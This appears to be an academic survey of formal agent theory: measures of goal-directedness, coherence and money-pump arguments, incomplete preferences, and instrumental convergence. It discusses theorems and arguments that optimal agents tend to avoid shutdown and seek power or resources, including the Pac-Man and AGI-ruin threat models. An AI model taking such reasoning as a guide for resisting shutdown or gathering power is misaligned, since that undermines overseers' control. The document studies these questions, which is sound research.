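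Adaptation seems the more relevant property for anyone worried about what a system will do when people try to stop it. A thermostat, for example, will not find a way round an obstacle. But the adaptation test requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave, and Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues show that the test gives opposite results for two versions of essentially the same mouse model, one with those labels and one without.

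### Is agency in the system or in the description?

The answers from all three formal proposals depend on choices the observer makes. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out the thing an agent wants, the procedure may label a step towards it as the goal. The Working Group concedes the same in its example of Mr Jones, who has no agency over the grass once his sprinkler breaks but can still walk around his garden.

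Abel and colleagues generalise this into the claim that agency always depends on a "reference frame". They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior choice. For example, when a person holds a stick, an observer may count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the thermostat, whose policy is fixed, adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

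Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, reaches a similar view by comparing the sciences. A slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, and a computer scientist sees a distributed algorithm. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, since it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. Hallgren regards these as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, but they also lead to different predictions. The cognitive scientist's description implies that the mould carries nothing over from one maze to the next, which an experiment could check.

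Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns a maze with no cheese in it. MEG is zero there for every behaviour, so by this measure a mouse that searches hard is no more goal-directed than one that wanders at random. They describe the measure correctly, but the objection is weak. MacDermott and colleagues say that a score measures evidence of a goal, and that a lack of evidence does not show the lack of a goal. A score of zero in an empty maze therefore means only that the mouse's behaviour there provides no evidence either way.

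Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. MEG sometimes can't separate them even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later, so the scores may not show whether the earlier outcome is an end or only a means. Further experiments help. One could offer the mouse a yellow block or, as Kenton and colleagues do, cut the link between the means and the end. No finite set of experiments rules out every alternative, but that is true in every science and is not usually a reason to call a hypothesis subjective.

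Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems do not encode goals directly, although they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. Sorting data points is a very simple goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that act over time.

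Other critics draw the opposite lesson and want definitions to depend more on a system's internal workings. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails at least the second requirement, because the relationship between heating and temperature exists only in its design. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from behaviour makes behaviour the definition of agency, and behaviour can mislead. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) is stricter and requires that actions originate within the system and that the system determine its own goals. The parcel robot would not qualify, since its designers wrote its utilities.

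The rise of products sold as "agents" has made this dispute more practical. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings found in 1995 that the word had no single accepted definition. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* accepts the word as a useful shorthand but warns that it can hide how language models compute. In *Critique of the Agent Model*, Xing and colleagues (2026) separate "agentic" systems, whose competence lies in workflows engineers have built around a model, from "agentive" ones, which have internalised their goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In their view, only agentive systems have genuine agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is more permissive, but still excludes a language model that keeps no memory between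 interactions and a robot that follows a preset path.

Defenders of the behavioural definitions can reply that the system's boundary can be moved. An experimenter can treat a language model, its memory files and the program that calls it in a loop as one system, and test whether that system adapts when its actions have different effects. If it does, it will work around obstacles whether its goal is stored in the weights or in a text file. The location still matters to an engineer who wants to change the goal, since a text file is much easier to edit. The charge of circularity also has less force against the adaptation test, because the test depends on what a system would do in conditions that nobody has yet observed, and can therefore rule out a rock that merely fits its pipe.

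The score depends on the chosen frame, but this is less damaging than the word "subjective" suggests. Once someone has chosen the room, the heater and the measure of comfort, the thermostat's score depends only on the system and is 0.69 for every observer. The choice need not be arbitrary either, because someone who fears that a system will resist shutdown has a good reason to include the shutdown button among the variables.

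This matters for the claim that agents are a separate subject. Definitions that mention only observations, actions and outcomes allow a theory that is independent of mechanism, while a definition like Xing and colleagues' makes agency depend partly on how a system is built. Much of the theory doesn't require choosing between them, because its theorems usually start from a premise such as "this policy is optimal for this utility function", which a thermostat can satisfy whether or not it counts as an agent. The choice becomes important when someone wants to apply a theorem to a machine whose utility function nobody wrote down.

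## Must a capable agent act as if it had a utility function?

We may have reason to expect a machine to behave as if it had a utility function even if nobody wrote one into it. An agent whose choices among some goods fit no utility function over those goods may accept a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. If capable agents avoid such losses, theorists can treat them as maximisers of expected utility without knowing how they work. That would give a separate theory of agents the kind of general, informative result it needs.

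### The theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that compares lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. For the parcel robot, setting off on a low battery is a lottery with a 40% chance of a prompt delivery and a 60% chance of none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the theorem's four axioms:

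- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
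- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome o, such that

X is at least as good as Y ⇔ Σ<sub>o</sub> P<sub>X</sub>(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ<sub>o</sub> P<sub>Y</sub>(o) · u(o)

The two sums are the expected utilities of X and Y. Continuity guarantees that the robot finds some gamble exactly as good as a late delivery, and that gamble gives a late delivery its utility of 90. The numbers 100, 90 and 0 then determine the robot's choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries. The scale is arbitrary, so 10, 9 and 0 would describe the same preferences.

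The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over lotteries and that the probabilities are known. A later theorem by Leonard Savage drops the second assumption by deriving the probabilities from the agent's preferences too. Neither theorem explains why a machine should satisfy the axioms.

### The money pump

The usual reason for thinking that a capable agent must act as if it had a utility function is that an agent whose preferences don't fit one can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 each time. It has A again and is 3 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

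Inconsistent beliefs can be just as costly. An agent that thinks rain and a dry day are each 60% likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

Many people in AI safety have concluded from examples like these that capable agents will come to act as expected-utility maximisers. They reason that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to waste what it values, and that capable agents will not knowingly do this. Thornley traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and Yudkowsky has defended it at length. Yudkowsky argues that a very capable agent may still be inconsistent, but not in ways obvious enough for people to foresee, because whatever made the agent capable would already have removed those inconsistencies.

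The pressure could come from the agent noticing its losses and changing how it acts, or from a training process that gives low scores to cyclic behaviour.

### Is there a theorem behind the inference?

Thornley denies that anyone has proved the second step, that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk wasting what it values. The pump above shows only that an agent's strict preferences should not run in a circle. The betting argument concerns beliefs and doesn't constrain preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent's policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances, if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money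 pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this was an odd definition of "coherence theorem", and thought it unfair to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption. He also proved a small theorem that an agent has no circular preferences if no series of swaps can pump it. By the end the two agreed on the mathematics: if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, avoiding dominated policies makes it an expected-utility maximiser. The argument therefore depends heavily on completeness.

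Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something, because it rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, and adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

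A money pump can also work on an agent with gaps in its preferences. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar less in the agent's pocket. The agent prefers A to A− but ranks B neither above nor below either one. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

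At each step, though, the agent could have refused to trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse A− and keep B. It ends with A or B, neither of which is worse than what it started with, and it still ranks neither above the other.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to take the worse of two options, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids X because the agent earlier turned down something better, W, and the only alternative, Y, is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than W. Both remaining options are then worse than W, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned W down.

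### Two people and a pizza

John Wentworth once held a similar view and later gave it up. In an earlier essay, he compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and concluded that nobody could exploit such an agent. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee misses gains its members could get by signing a contract.

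In their example, John and David share a pizza. John rates mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1, while David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have no preference there. No utility function fits their joint preferences if "no preference" has to mean "equally good", because anchovy would then equal both mushroom and pepperoni, making those two equal even though both people prefer pepperoni.

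Suppose, to simplify their set-up, that on half of all nights the two have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John would veto the first swap and David the second. Before they know which kind of night it is, they have four possible plans.

| Plan | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
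|---|---|---|
| Never swap (both use their vetoes) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Swap only mushroom for anchovy | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Swap only anchovy for pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Make both swaps | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Both do better by agreeing to both swaps than by using their vetoes. The chance of anchovy is still one half, but the other half of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If the anchovy nights were twice as common, David could give up his veto on a random half of them, and the chance of anchovy would still be the same. Under the contract, the pair acts as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, and that it will stop changing only when a utility function describes it.

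The example also shows that Thornley's rule is not enough when the agent is uncertain. On any single night, refusing the swap never leaves the pair with something worse than what it turned down. The loss appears only when one compares the plans before knowing which night it is. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting such a loss is irrational. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, which here means making both swaps. They reject the principle that an agent may decline a gamble if the alternative is certain not to turn out worse.

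Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the veto causes the loss, and that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without using vetoes. An agent that looks ahead can choose the better plan without first completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to sign a contract. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated the point about short-sighted agents, and suggested that a designer or a training process could look ahead for them. That is plausible, but the pressure to complete the preferences then comes from whoever or whatever shapes the agent, and a designer who wants to keep the gaps can try to do so. Thornley wants to keep them because they might let an agent accept being switched off.

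### Does the agent complete its preferences anyway?

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's defence into theorems. They build on a choice rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, where he argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. It discards any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences, chooses freely among the rest, and breaks later ties against plans that an earlier comparison ruled out. Petersen proves that if an agent follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of its decision problem, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. In the pizza example, the agent would discard the plan of never swapping and take any of the other three.

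Wentworth replied that this agent completes its preferences at the start instead of gradually. Whichever of the three plans it picks, its later behaviour will fit some complete ranking. Wentworth argued that when asking whether an agent will let people switch it off, only what it does matters, not the plans it might have chosen.

Petersen's answer uses the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had not foreseen. Here the rule can force a choice between things the agent can't compare, but there is a limit. If there are no chance events and comparability is transitive, the options can be divided into groups so that the agent can compare two options only when they are in the same group.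 Its choice will then always stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

Each is right about a different kind of prediction. A utility function is good enough for predicting what one agent will do once it has chosen its plan, but it can mislead us about which plan the agent will choose, or what a thousand copies of it will do. A maximiser that is indifferent between the plans would also choose arbitrarily, but a small bonus on one plan would make every copy choose it. Copies with a gap might go on choosing different plans despite the bonus.

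The two sides therefore need different premises. Thornley and Petersen assume that the agent can plan ahead and that nothing else pushes it towards a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell assume that someone fixes the agent's behaviour in advance and has the power to enforce it. They also assume that the members of the committee expect the same offers, and they acknowledge that there may be no contract that suits both John and David if their expectations differ. Neither set of premises follows from the agent being capable.

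### Coherent about what?

Shah's separate objection applies even if every capable agent maximises expected utility. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that it is a maximiser unless we also know what its utility function is about. Even a robot that only twitches counts as a maximiser, and no trader can exploit it. The money pump also assumes that the agent cares about which good it ends up with and how much money it has, since an agent that valued trading in circles would have paid 3 for something it wanted.

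Shah claims only that coherence can't establish that capable AI systems will have goals, and that other arguments might. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that the reasoning is technically sound, but thinks it "misses an important connection" between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. This seems right for an agent that already cares about some outcomes but pursues them inconsistently, because becoming consistent would help it bring them about. The twitching robot would have no such reason to change.

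Training may supply the missing premise. Developers usually score a system by its results, and a system that twitches or trades in circles gets poor ones. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people build AI, and experience with training could prove it wrong.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) develops this argument by comparing two trading programs. The first maximises only profit. The second copies the first whenever the first's choice is legal and otherwise makes no trade. The second program also maximises a utility function, one that depends on its actions as well as on the state of the world. It is no easier to exploit, but it has a constraint that the first lacks. The open questions are which program is cheaper to train and which one companies will prefer to use. The first is probably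 easier to train, because profits come in daily while courts take much longer to decide what was legal. A developer could train the profit-seeker and then train a second system to imitate it within the law, at perhaps twice the cost.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales recommends using several models of an advanced system's decisions instead of relying on expected utility alone. Bales also thinks that finding the right formal model sometimes matters less than working out which goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

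### Alternatives to a single utility function

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) deliberately drop two of the axioms. Their case against completeness starts from the practice of training language models by asking people which of two answers is better. A person who has to choose between answers they can't compare may choose differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system learning from those choices will underestimate how rational the person is. In their model, a system always defers to a rational person, but it may override someone who seems irrational unless it tracks its uncertainty about what that person wants.

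Giving up continuity allows some instructions to have absolute priority. Suppose a language model must obey its operator before it considers how good its answer is. Let X be obeying with an excellent answer, Y obeying with a mediocre one, and Z disobeying. The model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but no gamble between X and Z is better than Y, because every such gamble includes some chance of disobeying. Representing this ranking takes two numbers per option, compared in order, rather than one. The ranking is still complete and transitive, so no series of trades that the model prefers at each step can bring it back to where it started. The drawback is that the quality of the answer matters only when actions tie on the risk of disobedience. If every action carries a slightly different risk, quality will never affect the choice.

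*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (Richard Ngo, 2026) describes an agent whose beliefs usually agree with nearby beliefs but not necessarily with distant ones, because keeping every belief consistent with every other is too much work for a real mind. In this model, actions and goals are also beliefs. "I will move my arm" counts as an action because the nervous system makes it true when the agent believes it.

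Ngo's example is a runner who has a 36% chance of winning next month's race with training and 4% without. The runner thinks there is a 25% chance that they will train, and so a 12% chance that they will win:

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

Active inference, a theory of the brain, represents a goal as a belief whose probability is held artificially high. If the runner's belief in winning is fixed at 28%, the runner's other beliefs are consistent with this only if the chance of training rises to 75%. That is an improvement, but a runner who wants to win should simply train. If the belief in winning is fixed above 36%, no amount of training can justify it, so the runner has to believe something false about the race.

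Ngo instead treats the goal as a force that pulls the belief in winning upwards, while evidence holds other beliefs in place. The runner has good evidence about how much training helps, so those two probabilities barely move. Nothing holds down the belief "I will train", because believing it makes it true, so it can rise almost to 100%. The model also allows for procrastination, since a runner can believe that training is a good idea without believing that they are the sort of person who will do it.

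In this picture, a utility function appears only in an ideal limit where goals have extremely weak influence compared with evidence. Ngo thinks it might then be possible to define one from the agent's choices. The framework is still informal and has no theorem about how well such an agent would perform or how much a clever trader could take from it. Ngo also leaves open whether the agent could escape a poor but stable set of beliefs, such as a runner's settled expectation of staying on the sofa.

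## Why would agents with different goals take the same steps?

We can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function, because the function could be about anything. But according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with many different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, so an observer could predict some of an agent's steps without knowing its final goal. The parcel robot has a reason to recharge, and it would still have one if its goal were to wash windows.

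Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though they have good reason to file them whatever they want from life.

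Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and requires this to be true for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and lists five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
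- Goal-content integrity: an agent will work towards its present goal in future only if it still has that goal.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more out of the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

Almost every item has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Knowledge takes time to acquire, and an agent with access to good advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

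Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent with no rivals and mature technology would have a reason to keep expanding to gain resources under an extremely wide range of goals. Even an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action served its goal better. Agents that lack the technology, or that compete with others of similar power, may lose more by expanding than they gain.

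Some critics dispute the details. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support a dangerous version of the thesis. Most of the debate, though, is about how to get from "this would help with most goals" to "most agents would do it".

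### Plans without a planner

Bostrom's argument is about agents that recognise what would help them, but part of it seems to hold for plans alone. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes this part with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. Once designers impose an end that a system must pursue for a long time in a particular environment, certain conditions become necessary for that end, as battery charge is for delivering parcels.

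MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2023) makes a much stronger claim about plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger considers every possible plan that would succeed in producing a fast computer emulation of a human brain, and expects that carrying out one picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, would very probably kill everyone. Bensinger argues that the task is so hard that success usually requires acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to take control of resources and remove threats. Human bodies are a resource, and humans are a threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger therefore places the danger "in the cognitive work" rather than in a special feature of the agent.

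In this form the thesis would suit a separate theory of agents very well, because it applies no matter who or what produced the plan. But Bensinger offers a judgement about the space of plans without counting them, and allows that some successful plans are safe.

Alex Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, thinks the argument needs assumptions about the planner. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. The doors make it impossible to eat both fruits, but they don't determine which one Turner eats. Likewise, the world determines which plans would work, but the claim that most successful plans are dangerous only helps predict what an agent will do when combined with an assumption about how the agent picks plans.

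Suppose that 1,000 plans would produce the emulation and 990 of them are dangerous. A system that picks a plan at random will pick a dangerous one 99% of the time, unless it discards the dangerous ones first. If the best dangerous plan works 90% of the time and the best safe plan 70%, discarding the dangerous plans lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. The world determines how large the loss is, but systems can differ in whether they accept it. The danger lies in the task itself only when no safe plan exists, as when the task is to torture everyone forever.

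A commenter on Turner's post replied that facts about most possibilities can still explain what happens in a particular case. If someone closes a sliding door between two containers of gas, neither side will hold more than 55% of the particles, because extremely few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very fast could in principle trap more on one side, but this hardly affects the explanation. The commenter did not claim to know whether AI is like the gas.

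We have good physical reasons to treat the arrangements of a gas as roughly equally likely. Bensinger treats an AI's plans similarly because he thinks machine learning, as practised in 2023, was on course to produce systems whose plans resemble random ones more than those of very clever humans. Human brains, he argues, contain a lot of complicated machinery that training would not reproduce. That may be right, but it is a claim about machine learning, and the argument was supposed to hold whatever produced the plan.

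### Two doors

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study which actions are optimal for most goals, where a goal is a way of assigning rewards to the states of a Markov decision process.

Suppose an agent faces two doors, each of which locks once the agent has gone through. The first leads to a single final outcome, A. The second leads to a choice between two, B and C. The agent will stay in its final outcome forever, so only the reward there matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

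| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Optimal door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | First |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | First |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Second |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Second |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Second |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Second |

Four of the six assignments favour the second door. If there were 99 outcomes behind that door and one behind the first, and all 100 rewards were different, the highest reward would be behind the second door in 99% of the assignments.

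Turner and colleagues' proof uses a symmetry instead of counting. If an assignment favours the first door, swapping the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward behind the second. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so each one that favours the first door has its own partner that favours the second, and the first door can't be favoured by more assignments than the second. This works whenever the possibilities behind one door include a copy of those behind the other, apart from the names of the states, and the agent can reach them only through those doors. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the door with more options as favour the other. Their theorems use "most" in this sense, which allows for a tie.

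They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E<sub>R</sub>[V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. E<sub>R</sub> is the average over reward functions. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the room behind the first door has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The room behind the second has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With 99 outcomes to choose from, the power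 is 0.99.

The best-known application is to shutdown. In many models, being switched off is a state that the agent can never leave, which makes it one final outcome among many. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and has several other long-run patterns to settle into, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most rearrangements of its rewards. Their example is Pac-Man with its usual rules but any scoring system. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single frozen screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most scoring systems, although few of them resemble the real one. An agent's incentives around a particular off switch also depend on details such as what the agent believes about the person pressing it.

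A separate theory of agents needs results like this one. Its premises are about states, actions and rewards, and someone who knows only the layout of the doors can use it to guess what the agent will probably do. It also answers part of the objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function, because rewards in the model attach to states, so an agent can't get credit for an action just because it is that action. Rohin Shah, who made that objection to the coherence arguments, co-wrote the paper.

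Turner and colleagues make strong assumptions, most of which they list. The number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, and its policy is optimal, which trained policies rarely are. Their definition of power also counts everything that some policy could achieve, so a person with a pen and a lottery form has the power to win, because one way of filling in the form would win. They suggest instead measuring power by the best policy that the agent knows of.

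The optimal route doesn't always lead to the state with more power, either. In one of their examples, the agent can take a longer road to a junction that leads to three final outcomes, or a direct road to a junction that leads to only two of them. The first junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the direct road is optimal two thirds of the time, because the longer road is better only when the best outcome is the one the direct road can't reach.

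The model also doesn't show what happens to other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would take it from others. They also warn that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom is wrong to infer what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but trying to become one takes a lot of time and usually fails. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

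A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

Gallow then tests the inference with a model in which an agent's desires give a number D(W) to every complete way the world could go, W. We know only three things about these numbers. They all have the same expected value μ, each is as likely to be a given distance above μ as below it, and they are independent of one another. The agent chooses the act A with the highest expected utility, Σ<sub>W</sub> P<sub>A</sub>(W) · D(W), where P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

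The reason is again a symmetry. If we replace every D(W) with its mirror image around μ, 2μ − D(W), the new desires are just as probable as the old ones, and they reverse every preference between two acts. This holds even if one act is "take over the power grid" and the other is "carry on working".

This is compatible with the two-door example. The second door is better in four of the six cases there because the agent gets to choose again, between B and C, after going through it. If a coin decided between B and C instead, the second door would be worth the average of their rewards. The first door would be better when A has a reward of 3, the second when A has a reward of 1, and they would tie when A has a reward of 2. Neither door would have an overall advantage, so the second door's advantage comes entirely from the later choice.

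Gallow agrees that such an advantage exists, and finds that agents with random desires have a bias towards acts that give them more choices later. There is also a bias towards preserving their own desires, as Bostrom supposed and contrary to Southan and colleagues. A third bias, towards acts that leave less to chance, is not on Bostrom's list. It appears when there are at least three acts and the numbers D(W) follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act then has a standard deviation of

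σ · √(Σ<sub>W</sub> P<sub>A</sub>(W)²)

which is σ for an act with a certain result and about 0.71σ for an act that amounts to a fair coin toss between two results. The toss averages two results, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme, and it is a little less likely than the other acts to be the best one available, or the worst. In a choice between the toss and two acts with certain results, the toss is best about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. This doesn't obviously favour survival or self-improvement. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may be less able to foresee what it will do, and a very disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its own existence.

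Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and denies that wanting more choices later is the same as wanting power in any ordinary sense, though the two might overlap in some decisions. Gallow concludes that the biases that do exist give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. This conclusion rests on granting that an AI would have desires and that they would be like a random sample, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

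Whether agents with different goals take the same steps depends largely on whether they care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Gallow defends including both kinds of preference with the example of an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π and might not want to take time off to disempower humanity. If an agent's desires are random and range over complete histories of the world, it is as likely to dislike taking over the power grid as to like it. Turner and colleagues' agent chooses the better outcome whatever the route, unless the states along the way carry rewards of their own. An AI trained to get results would probably fall between the two, since its developers score results but can also penalise methods.

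### How far power ranks an agent's options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the thesis gets something important right and tries to state it more generally than Turner and colleagues did. Tarsney's agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, can have any utility function over the final outcomes, and maximises expected utility. It need not collect rewards step by step. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation because it is standard, and is sceptical of the money-pump arguments for it.

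The agent's utility function is random in a minimal sense. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less probable, no region of possible functions has zero probability, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. One range can be wider than another in several senses, and for each sense Tarsney proves how an agent with a random utility function will choose between two options.

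| One option gives more power than the other if | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| It offers all of the other's lotteries and more | Above 50% |
| All of the other's lotteries lie strictly inside its own range | 100% |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | At least 50% |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries lies strictly inside its own range | Above 50% |

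"Strictly inside" means that the stronger option offers every lottery the weaker one does, with room to adjust the probabilities a little in any direction. This explains the 100%, because the agent can take the best lottery from the weaker option and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Relabelling treats outcomes as interchangeable, as Turner and colleagues' swap does.

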